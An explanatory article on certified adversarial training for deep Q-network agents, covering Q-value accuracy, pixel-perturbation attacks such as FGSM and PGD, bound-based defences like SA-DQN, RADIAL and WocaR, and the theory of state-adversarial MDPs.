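# Certified Adversarial Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Effect on Learned Values

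## What do an agent's Q-values mean, and how can a small change to the screen upset them?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned, and the agent can work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a skilled agent choose a losing move. Certified adversarial training is a family of methods that try to prevent this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The aim is that no small change to the input can alter the agent's choice of action.

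Certified adversarial training changes an agent's Q-values, the numbers it uses to compare actions, and critics argue that this makes them worse. In *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) argues that ordinary training gives an agent knowledge of the actions it does not choose ("counterfactual values") and that training for robustness makes it lose that knowledge. Whether this is right depends partly on what a Q-value is supposed to measure, which is not obvious.

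### How an agent learns its Q-values

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single Atari frame doesn't meet this condition because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), therefore gave the network a stack of the last four frames as the state, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. The reward was the change in the game's score.

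A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The Q-value Q_π(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. If π is the best possible policy, this value is written Q\*(s, a). Acting greedily means taking the highest-valued action in every state, and doing so with Q\* is optimal. For an inferior action, Q\* is the value of making that mistake once and playing perfectly afterwards, as Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Increasing the Action Gap*.

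The agent begins without Q\* and has to estimate it. Q-learning does this with the help of an identity, the Bellman equation, that Q\* must satisfy:

Q\*(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that follows. After each step, Q-learning computes the bracket from its current estimates and moves Q(s, a) towards this target. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent, whose estimate for firing was 5.0, fires a shot and scores a point (r = 1). Its estimates for the three actions in the next state are 4.0, 5.0 and 3.0. The largest is 5.0, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95, which is 0.95 above the old estimate. A learner that keeps its values in a table and uses a step size of 0.1 would raise its estimate for firing from 5.0 to 5.095. A DQN computes its values with a neural network, so it takes the squared difference, about 0.90,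 as its temporal-difference (TD) loss and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. Some versions use the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors.

The target in this update contains an estimate of the next state's value, so an error in that estimate passes back to the current state. The loss involves only the action the agent took. The values of the other actions in that state may still shift, because all actions share most of the network's weights, but they are corrected directly only when the agent tries those actions. A DQN in training therefore sometimes acts at random. In the 2013 experiments, the probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there.

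Two techniques stabilize the learning. A replay memory stores past steps (a million frames in the work of Mnih and colleagues), and the network trains on random samples from it because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. A target network, a periodically refreshed copy of the main network, computes the targets so that they stay fixed between refreshes. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) refreshed this copy every 10,000 steps in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*.

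Training also clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings can work for games with very different scoring. A Q-value therefore does not predict the score shown on the screen. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the game awards thousands of points.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Taking a maximum over uncertain estimates tends to give a value that is too high. If three actions in a state are all truly worth 5.0 and their estimates are 5.6, 5.0 and 4.4, the estimates are right on average, but the highest, which is the one used in the target, is 0.6 too high. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the true values are equal and the errors cancel out without all being zero, the maximum exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where m is the number of actions and C is the mean squared error.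 In the example, that minimum is 0.35. For independent errors drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the expected excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.5 with three actions and about 0.89 with 18, the most actions in any of the early Atari experiments. Because each target feeds the next, the excess spreads backwards to earlier states.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two estimates, one to select the best action and the other to supply its value. The first estimate would still select the action it rates at 5.6. The second, trained on different data, might rate that action at 4.8 or 5.3 and has no particular tendency to overestimate it. Double DQN applies this idea with little extra computation by using the current network to select the action and the target network to evaluate it.

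DQN's value estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games van Hasselt and colleagues tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell just as its estimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN brought the estimates much closer to the returns the agents earned and raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation, because its target network is an older copy of the network it is meant to check. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the 2015 agents had never scored a point. Training two Q-functions, each on the other's evaluations, reduced the overestimation in 42 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47. But when the two functions had entirely separate networks,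 the estimates were often too low and the advantage over Double DQN in aggregate score shrank from 31% to 23%, so lower estimates do not reliably mean better play. Because standard agents also routinely overestimate, a finding that certified agents' values are too high needs a comparison with a standard agent's values, measured in the same way.

### Level, order and action gap

A Q-function can be wrong in three ways. Its level is wrong when its values as a whole are above or below the returns they should predict. If every Q-value rose by the same amount, the agent's choices would not change. Its order is wrong when it ranks a worse action above a better one. Its action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest values in a state, can be too small or too large even when the order is right. The invented example below has a paddle that can move left, stay put or move right.

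| Q-function | Left | Stay | Right | What is wrong | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values (Q\*) | 10 | 9 | 4 | Nothing | Left |
| A | 13 | 12 | 7 | Level: everything is 3 too high | Left |
| B | 10 | 4 | 9 | Order: the two inferior actions have changed places | Left |
| C | 10 | 9.9 | 4 | Action gap: 0.1 instead of 1 | Left |
| D | 9 | 10 | 4 | Order: the best action ranks second | Stay |

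Agents with Q-functions A, B and C all choose the best action in this state, and would play the whole game perfectly if the same held in every state. Only D lowers the score. B's error doesn't affect the score until something prevents the agent from taking its first choice. The agent then moves right, which is the worst option, because B assigns it a value nearly as high as that of moving left.

C's error also doesn't show in undisturbed play, but it leaves the agent fragile. If training noise or a tampered input can shift each value by up to δ, the best action is certain to stay on top only when the action gap exceeds 2δ. The true values can therefore tolerate shifts of almost 0.5, but C's can tolerate shifts of only almost 0.05. However, a gap can't be judged on its own, because multiplying every Q-value by ten also multiplies both the gap and the effect of any disturbance on the values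 by ten.

Some methods depart from Q\* deliberately. Bellemare and colleagues observe that when a problem can be solved exactly, only the values of the optimal actions matter, so they design update rules that lower the values of inferior actions. One such rule, advantage learning, subtracts from each action's target a fraction α of the amount by which that action's value trails the best one. In the long run, this multiplies every shortfall by 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the values 10, 9 and 4 become 10, 8 and −2. The second and third values are now wrong as forecasts, but the best action still ranks first, and its lead over the second-best (the action gap) has doubled.

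The theorem behind this rule assumes that the learner can represent the Q-function exactly, which is not guaranteed with a neural network. Even so, when the rule replaced the ordinary update in DQN, the agent scored significantly better in 37 of 60 Atari games and worse in one. Its value estimates in Space Invaders were also lower and more realistic. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that the wider gaps between action values were responsible, since taking the maximum biases estimates upward most when the values are close together.

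An inaccurate value for an inferior action is therefore not proof of damage. Advantage learning keeps the inferior actions in their proper order, but other rules in the same family don't always do so. Under some of them, the values of inferior actions never converge, yet the agent still ends up playing optimally. How much a wrong ranking matters depends on whether anyone or anything uses the order of the inferior actions.

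### Accurate compared with what?

The table treated Q\* as the true value, but other reference values are possible. Suppose that after some action, a perfect player would get a return of 10. The agent, which makes mistakes later, would get 8, or 3 if an adversary tampered with its input at every step. The agent's network estimates the action's value at 8.5. This estimate is 0.5 too high compared with the return of the agent's own policy, 1.5 too low compared with the optimal return, and 5.5 too high compared with the worst-case return under attack.

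All three yardsticks appear in the literature. The studies of double Q-learning use the agent's own policy. They let the agent play, record the discounted rewards that follow each state, and compare these with the network's predictions. "Overestimation" usually means that the predictions exceed these rewards, which anyone with the trained agent can check. Q-learning aims at Q\*, but Q\* generally can't be computed for a game played from pixels, so claims about it tend to rest on theory or on small artificial problems. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the worst-case value of a fixed policy as the lowest expected return to which any permitted adversary can reduce it. Experiments with attacks can give only an upper bound on this value, because a stronger attack might reduce the return further.

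Anyone who claims that a training method makes Q-values inaccurate has to say what the values should match, or two careful people can measure the same network and reach opposite verdicts. Q-values that matched an agent's worst-case return would look far too low in an ordinary game, while values that matched Q\* would look too high once an attack began.

### Small changes to the screen

In this literature, the adversary can usually change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, ε. A grey pixel takes a whole-number level from 0 to 255, which the software commonly rescales to a number between 0 and 1. The ε-ball around a state is the set of all inputs in which no pixel differs from its true value by more than ε. (Papers also use ε for the unrelated probability of a random action in training.) In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255, or one grey level, so a pixel at level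 120 could take any value from 119 to 121, a difference nobody would see.

Small changes to pixels can add up because the adversary may change every pixel at once. A stack of four frames contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values. Suppose the best action's Q-value exceeds the second-best's by 1, and changing any one pixel from black to white changes this gap by 0.01, with smaller changes having proportionally smaller effects. Changing one pixel by one grey level then changes the gap by about 0.00004. Changing every pixel by one level, each in the direction that shrinks the gap, reduces it by 28,224 × 0.01/255, or about 1.1, so the agent picks a different action. Random noise of the same size would typically change the gap by less than 0.01, because the effects of individual pixels would mostly cancel out.

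The attacker has to find the harmful direction for each pixel, and can get it from the network's own gradients. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes how a loss responds to each pixel, whereas training computes how the loss responds to each weight. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once and moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For a linear function, that would be the worst possible perturbation. Neural networks are only roughly linear over short distances, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and moves the input back into the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst input in the ball, so an agent that withstands both may still be vulnerable. Some researchers therefore want a proof, or certificate, that no input in the ball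 changes the action.

Most attacks only try to stop the agent from choosing its preferred action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely, and aimed their attack at the action with the lowest Q-value. They had to assume that the agent's Q-values were close to optimal. Against an agent with Q-function B in the table, such an attack would push the agent towards "stay", which has a Q-value of 4 in B but is really worth 9. The agent would lose 1 when it could have lost 6. An agent that ranks its inferior actions wrongly can therefore appear more robust under this kind of test than it is.

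Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents trained on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, some with DQN and some with TRPO and A3C, two algorithms that train a policy directly. In many cases FGSM with ε = 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, cut the average score by half or more. Converting the image back to ordinary 8-bit encoding erases a change that small, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers entering the network rather than the picture on a normal screen. The DQN agents were more susceptible than the others. Perturbations computed on one network also harmed separately trained networks for the same game, though less severely. The samples were small, with at most three agents for each game and algorithm and ten games for each result, but the drops were large, and later work found larger ones. Ten steps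 of PGD at one grey level cut the score of Zhang and colleagues' standard Pong agent from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

One remedy is to train the agent on attacked frames. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported preliminary success with this against FGSM, but it failed against stronger attacks. When Zhang and colleagues tested a Pong agent trained with half its frames under attack, it still scored −21 under PGD, and its score in undisturbed play had dropped to 10.1. They instead added to the loss a robustness penalty that covers the whole ε-ball around each training state.

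## How does certified training change the temporal-difference loss?

Zhang and colleagues call their method SA-DQN. "SA" stands for "state-adversarial", because the adversary changes the agent's observation of the state but not the state itself. An SA-DQN agent plays on undisturbed frames, and its TD loss has the usual form. The robustness penalty is a second term, which the training program computes on the same random sample of remembered steps:

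loss = the average over the sample of [ TD loss + κ · penalty(s) ]

penalty(s) = the larger of −c and the maximum over ŝ and a of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ]

In the penalty, a\* is the action with the highest Q-value at the true state s, ŝ ranges over the ε-ball around s, and a ranges over all the other actions. The bracketed term is the amount by which the Q-value of a exceeds that of a\* at ŝ. If its maximum is positive, some permitted perturbation changes the agent's choice. If the maximum is negative, a\* has the highest Q-value everywhere in the ball, and the maximum's absolute value is the smallest margin between a\* and any other action. The weight κ scales the penalty relative to the TD loss.

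Suppose firing has a Q-value of 5.0 at the true state and moving left has 4.6. At the worst input in the ball, firing drops to 4.7 and moving left rises to 4.9. The penalty is 0.2, which adds 0.002 to the loss with κ = 0.01. To reduce the penalty, training has to raise the value of firing or lower the value of moving left at that input.

The floor, −c, limits how low the penalty can go. If c were 0.1, the penalty would reach −0.1 once firing led by 0.1 everywhere in the ball, and a wider lead would not reduce it further. Without the floor, training could keep lowering the loss by driving the values further apart. The lead that the penalty encourages therefore depends on c, but Zhang and colleagues describe c only as "a small positive constant" and list no value. Because of the floor, the penalty has an effect even when ε is 0 and the ball contains only the true state. It then favours an action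 gap of at least c in undisturbed play.

The penalty contains no reward term. It treats the agent's current highest-valued action, a\*, as correct, much as training an image classifier treats the label as correct, and it protects that choice whether it is good or bad. The TD loss directly corrects only the value of the action taken, while the penalty changes the values of a\* and its strongest competitor even if the agent took neither.

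An untrained agent's highest-valued action is close to arbitrary, which is a good reason to introduce the penalty late. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 6 million steps. They applied no penalty for the first 1.5 million, raised ε from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million, and held it there for the last 500,000. They chose κ from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The other settings matched those of the standard agents, except that the SA-DQN agent for RoadRunner updated its target network every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000, which helped it converge. Comparing the two RoadRunner agents therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

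### Searching the ball and bounding it

The maximum over the ball is the hard part of the penalty to compute. An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. If each can go up one grey level, go down one or stay the same, the ball contains 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. No program can try them all, so Zhang and colleagues tested two substitutes for the exact maximum.

One way to search for the worst input is with PGD, the gradient attack described earlier. PGD can miss that input, so the penalty may be at its minimum even when a harmful input exists.

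The alternative is to calculate an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is negative, no input in the ball can change the action, so the calculation is a certificate. If the bound is positive, the action may or may not be safe.

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. A sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom, and smallest in the opposite case. Most layers then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. For each action, the last layer produces a range that contains every Q-value the network can give that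 action anywhere in the ball.

An invented network has two inputs and two actions, with h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Q₁ = 2h and Q₂ = h. The true input is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can range from 0.4 to 0.6, and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. So x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is always positive, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

| Quantity | At the true input | Lowest in the ball | Highest in the ball |
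|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Q₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q₁ − Q₂ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The difference Q₁ − Q₂ equals h, which is at least 0.1 everywhere in the ball, so bounding the difference directly certifies action 1. Separate bounds on Q₁ and Q₂ can't certify it because their intervals overlap between 0.2 and 0.5. Those intervals allow Q₂ to be 0.5 while Q₁ is 0.2, which would make the agent switch to action 2. This combination can't occur because both values depend on the same h: Q₂ is 0.5 only when h is 0.5, and Q₁ is then 1.0.

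The choice of bound also affects what the network learns. SA-DQN bounds the difference directly, so the worst case in this example is −0.1, which is already negative. With separate intervals, the penalty would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and training would alter a network that no permitted attack can fool. If h stayed as it is, the intervals would stop overlapping only when Q₁, which is now twice Q₂, was at least five times Q₂.

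If the program uses intervals throughout a deep network, it loses the same information at every layer. Tighter methods preserve more of it by working backwards from the difference between two Q-values. They rewrite this difference in terms of earlier and earlier layers until it is a weighted sum of pixels, whose maximum over the ball is easy to compute. In the example, Q₂ − Q₁ = −h = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

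This rewriting is exact only when each ReLU is linear over its range of inputs. When a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, the method bounds the function between straight lines, which is called convex relaxation. If the input ranges from −0.15 to 0.25, the upper line rises from 0 to 0.25 over that range, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of about 0.09, although the real output is 0. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and even a tight method can fail to certify an action that no perturbation changes.

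Interval bounds take roughly as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Earlier work had found that such loose bounds make training unstable, so Zhang and colleagues combined them with the backward method. The combination takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass. On a single graphics card, training took about 15 hours for a standard agent, 40 for SA-DQN with PGD and 50 for SA-DQN with relaxation.

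Only the version with relaxation yielded certificates. Over 50 test episodes at ε = 1/255, the bounds certified 100% of its actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. They certified no actions in any of the four games for the standard agents or the SA-DQN agents trained with PGD. A rate of zero doesn't show that an attack would succeed, and the PGD-trained Pong agent still won every point under a ten-step attack. Either that attack missed the harmful inputs or the bounds were too loose to prove the agent's stability, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. Training a network to make a bound small also tends to make the bound tighter, so the difference in certification rates overstates the difference in robustness.

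### A forerunner that left the Q-network alone

SA-DQN requires one network both to estimate values accurately and to choose actions that resist perturbation. A year earlier, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) had divided these tasks between two networks in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In RS-DQN (Robust Student-DQN), a Q-network learns with the ordinary TD loss, and a second network, the student, learns to choose the action the Q-network ranks highest. The student plays the game during and after training, and only the student receives robustness training.

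Fischer and colleagues tried two forms of this training. In one, PGD perturbs each state to change the student's chosen action, and the student learns to pick the Q-network's action anyway. In the other, an interval method bounds the student's outputs over the whole ε-ball, and the loss penalises bounds that allow a different action. The weight on this loss rises from 0% at frame 500,000 to 100% at frame 4 million, while ε rises to 1/255.

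They separated the networks because, in earlier work, applying adversarial training directly to a Q-network had severely hurt its performance. They argue that, with enough random exploration, the Q-network's values should still approach Q\* whatever the student learns, because the Q-network is trained with the usual loss. This argument rests on Q-learning theory, and the experiments didn't test it, since they measured scores and robustness rather than the accuracy of the values. The two networks also aren't fully independent, because the Q-network learns from the steps the student plays.

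Fischer and colleagues used the interval method to find the largest ε at which the student's action was provably unchanged. The average over 15 games of each title ranged from 1.08 grey levels in Pong to 2.03 in Freeway. For standard agents it was never more than 0.001. They interpret an average above 1 as proof that no change of one grey level can alter the action, but an average can exceed 1 even when some frames fall below 1. The protection also reduced performance in Pong, where the student scored 5.1 and the standard agent 20.2.

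### RADIAL: value difference times overlap

Later methods, like SA-DQN, put the penalty on the Q-network itself. RADIAL, short for "robust adversarial loss", appeared in 2021. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, define its loss as a weighted average:

loss = κ · (TD loss) + (1 − κ) · (adversarial loss)

This κ works differently from the one in SA-DQN. A value of 1 gives a standard agent, and lower values put more weight on robustness. The adversarial loss for a remembered step adds up one term for each action y:

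D(y) · max(0, high(y) − low(a) + ½D(y))

Here a is the action the agent took, and D(y) is the amount by which the Q-value of a exceeds that of y at the true state, or zero if y is at least as good. The bound high(y) is the upper end of the interval for y's Q-value, and low(a) is the lower end of the interval for a's. The difference high(y) − low(a) measures how far the two intervals overlap. The added ½D(y) is a margin, so the term falls to zero only when the intervals are at least ½D(y) apart.

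Multiplying by D(y) makes the loss depend on how much value a mistake would lose. If two actions are worth 5.0 and 4.9, confusing them does little harm, and their overlap adds little to the loss. If they are worth 5.0 and 1.0, the same overlap counts 40 times as much, and the larger margin increases the loss further. In the two-action example, with the agent taking action 1, D is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the overlap with its margin is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the loss is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. RADIAL penalises this network even though its action is already safe, because RADIAL uses a separate interval for each action. But these bounds take little computation. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their agents needed between a tenth and a half of the computation of Zhang and colleagues' agents.

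The training program treats D(y), and therefore the margin, as a constant at each update, so gradients do not pass through D(y). Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making a good action and a bad one equal in value, removing the distinction the agent needs to play. With D(y) held constant, the penalty pushes high(y) down and low(a) up. This can still move the Q-values at the true state, since each lies between the low and high bounds for its action.

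RADIAL's penalty is zero when ε is 0, because the intervals shrink to points that are further apart than the margin requires. Unlike SA-DQN's penalty, it therefore doesn't encourage a minimum action gap in undisturbed play. SA-DQN compares the highest-valued action only with its strongest competitor, while RADIAL compares the action taken with every action of lower value. In training, the action taken is sometimes random. If it has the second-highest value, the penalty separates it from all lower-valued actions but not from the highest-valued one, because D is zero for that pair. As written, the loss therefore reinforces the network's current order among inferior actions, even if that order is wrong.

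The Q-network in these experiments has a "dueling" design, in which each Q-value is the sum of a value for the state, V(s), and an advantage for the action, A(s, a). V(s) is the same for every action and can't affect which one ranks first, so RADIAL bounds only the advantages. V(s) cancels out when the loss subtracts low(a) from high(y), so the penalty has no direct effect on it.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a different adversarial loss, an upper bound on the TD loss under perturbation. It performed worse than the overlap loss for DQN agents, but they used the same idea for agents with continuous actions, such as simulated robots, where there are no separate actions whose intervals could overlap.

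### WocaR: estimating the return under attack

SA-DQN and RADIAL train the agent to keep its action stable in each state, but they don't account for how dangerous the state is or where the action leads. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are equally good without an adversary, but an adversary could cause a single wrong step beside the bomb, which would be fatal. A penalty on changes of action makes that step less likely, but gives the agent no reason to prefer the other route.

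Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), estimates the return that the agent would get if an adversary interfered at every future step. A second network, the worst-attack critic, learns this estimate. If W(s, a) is its value for action a in state s, its target is:

target = r + γ · min over a′ in R(s′) of W(s′, a′)

R(s′) is the set of actions that some perturbation of the next state could make the agent take. This update uses the value of the worst action in R(s′), whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. Liang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeating the exact update leads to the policy's worst-case value, which is its return under the strongest permitted attack. The critic learns from steps already in the replay memory, so training doesn't require a trained attacker or extra games.

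The reachable set R(s′) is as hard to compute exactly as SA-DQN's maximum, so the program uses bounds to find a set guaranteed to contain it. In the example network, the separate intervals leave both actions possible because the upper end for Q₂ (0.5) is above the lower end for Q₁ (0.2), although no perturbation can produce action 2. Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic values the two actions at 6 and 2. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94 with the true set, but 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98 with the larger one. Extra actions can only lower the minimum, so an exact calculation with the larger set would give a lower bound on the worst-case value.

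However, the critic is a neural network with errors, so its output is an estimate, not a proven bound. Liang and colleagues compared its estimates with actual rewards under the strongest attack then available, using two simulated walking robots. The estimates followed the same trend as the rewards during training, but on a different scale, because the training program normalises rewards. This supports using the critic to compare policies, but doesn't show that its values are accurate. The agents were also trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly, not with DQN.

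WocaR's full loss adds two weighted terms to the base algorithm's own. One of them falls when the policy gives more probability to actions with high worst-case values, which can lead the agent to choose the safer route. The other resembles SA-DQN's penalty and measures how much the policy can change within the ball, multiplied by an importance weight for the state:

w(s) = (highest Q-value in s) − (lowest Q-value in s)

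In Pong, this weight is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and small when the choice of action makes little difference. A DQN agent has no separate policy network, so the DQN version of WocaR applies these ideas to the greedy choice, the action with the highest Q-value. In Liang and colleagues' comparison on the same hardware, training took about 18 hours with WocaR, 17 with RADIAL and 35 with SA-DQN.

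The importance weight w(s) depends on the value of an action that the agent would never choose. If the network's Q-value for a disastrous action were almost as high as for the best one, w(s) would be small, and the state would get little protection where a mistake would do the most harm. RADIAL's D(y) has the same weakness. Both methods rely on the Q-values of inferior actions being at least roughly right, and Korkmaz argues that robust training makes those values less accurate.

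### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a DQN agent covers only the choice of action, for one network, one input and one ε. Anyone with the network's weights can try to compute a certificate, however the agent was trained, but training with bounds makes the attempt more likely to succeed. If an adversary changes only the input and this doesn't change the action, the reward and the next state are also unaffected.

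If every frame in an episode has a certificate, the attack can't change any of the agent's actions. The first action stays the same, so the second state is the same as without an attack, and its certificate applies too, and so on through the episode. Every frame had a certificate in the Pong tests of Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN agent, so no perturbation of one grey level could have changed its score in those episodes. A different start to the game leads to different frames, which need their own certificates. Oikarinen and colleagues reject the usual name "certified defense" as misleading because the training guarantees nothing about unchecked inputs.

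A single uncertified frame invalidates the argument. In BankHeist, 98.4% of actions were certified, so about one in 60 was not. If an attacker can change that action, the game may move into states that never occurred in the undisturbed episode, and the certificates for the original later frames don't apply to them. A certification rate of 98.4% therefore doesn't guarantee 98.4% of the score, or any other share of it. Finding the lowest possible score would require following every sequence of actions that the bounds allow, and n uncertified states with m possible actions in each give up to mⁿ sequences. For 100 such states with two actions each, that is about 10³⁰.

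Oikarinen and colleagues propose an estimate called the Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, the program uses bounds to list the actions that an attack might cause, makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value, and continues from there. This takes less computation than the exhaustive search because it follows one sequence of actions instead of mⁿ. They report that the estimate is often close to the exhaustive result, but it isn't a guarantee, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest total reward. Like the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, the method relies on the agent's own ranking of actions, so a wrong ranking can make the agent appear safer than it is.

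A certificate also covers only changes up to the chosen ε. If ε is one grey level, the certificate doesn't cover brightening the whole screen by two levels or changing a small patch of it by a large amount.

Finally, a certificate doesn't show that the Q-values are correct. A network that assigned 1 to "stay" and 0 to every other action, whatever was on the screen, would have a certificate on every frame for any ε, but it would play badly. In the earlier paddle example, an agent with Q-function A could have a certificate although its values are all too high, and one with Q-function D could have a certificate for the wrong action. Even when the top-ranked action is right, the order of the other actions can change within the ε-ball without affecting the certificate.

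## In theory, can an agent be both robust and optimal?

An agent can keep its choices stable under attack and still perform as well as possible in some tasks but not in others. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state problem in which no policy is best under attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this conflict disappears if no permitted perturbation changes which action is best. Most of the dispute is about how often that condition holds.

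### Adding an adversary to the decision process

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is an ordinary MDP plus a set B(s), for each state s, of observations that the adversary may show the agent instead of s. An adversary is a rule that picks one observation from each of these sets. The agent chooses its action from this observation, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state. In the Atari experiments, B(s) is the ε-ball around s.

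For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of each state satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average of [ r + γV(s′) ]

The average is over the action that π picks on seeing ŝ, and over the reward r and next state s′ that result from taking that action in s. The adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP, in which its actions are the observations it can show the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that a single deterministic adversary is the worst one for the agent in every state.

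Choosing the policy is harder, because the worst adversary changes with it. An optimal robust policy is one whose worst-case value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy may not exist in an SA-MDP, whereas an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best in every state.

### Three states and no best policy

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the states S1, S2 and S3 form a ring, and the agent can stay in its current state or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The printed transition probabilities don't quite fit this description, but the rewards and calculated values do. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any state appear to the agent as any other.

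Without an adversary, the best policy is to leave S1 and then stay put, which earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100 from any state. An adversary that shows the agent S2 when it is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, makes it do the opposite at every step.

| Policy | Worst-case value of S1 | Of S2 | Of S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
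| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Choose at random, 50:50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The other five deterministic policies also have a worst-case value of 0 in every state. Each policy stays when it sees one state and moves when it sees another, so the adversary can always show it a state that leads to the unrewarded action.

The adversary can show the agent any of the three states, so to earn 100 from S2, the agent must stay whichever state it sees. But then it also stays in S1 forever and earns 0 from there, while acting at random would earn 50. No policy is therefore best in all three states.

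The result depends on asking for one policy that is best from every starting state. If the game began in each state with a known probability, some policy would maximise the expected return. The result also depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that can see and remember its rewards could stay for one step, whatever it is shown. If it earns 1, it is in S2 or S3 and keeps staying. If it earns 0, it is in S1, so it moves on once and then stays. This policy earns 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states under any attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest such history-dependent policies as a topic for later work, but a DQN chooses each action from its current input alone.

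They also prove that an attack can lower the value by at most α times the largest change that a perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Here α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. If an agent always takes its highest-valued action, a perturbation either leaves that action unchanged or switches it to another, so the change is 0 or 1. For such an agent, the limit is informative only when no perturbation changes any action, in which case the attack does not lower the value.

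### When perturbations never change the best action

Li and colleagues start from that harmless case. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state as the part of B(s) in which the best actions are the same as in s:

B\*(s) = all s′ in B(s) for which argmax over a of Q\*(s′, a) = argmax over a of Q\*(s, a)

Here "argmax" means the set of actions that share the highest value. Their consistency assumption of policy is that B(s) = B\*(s) for every state s. Under this assumption, Q\* is ε-invariant everywhere, so no permitted perturbation can turn a state into one with a different optimal action.

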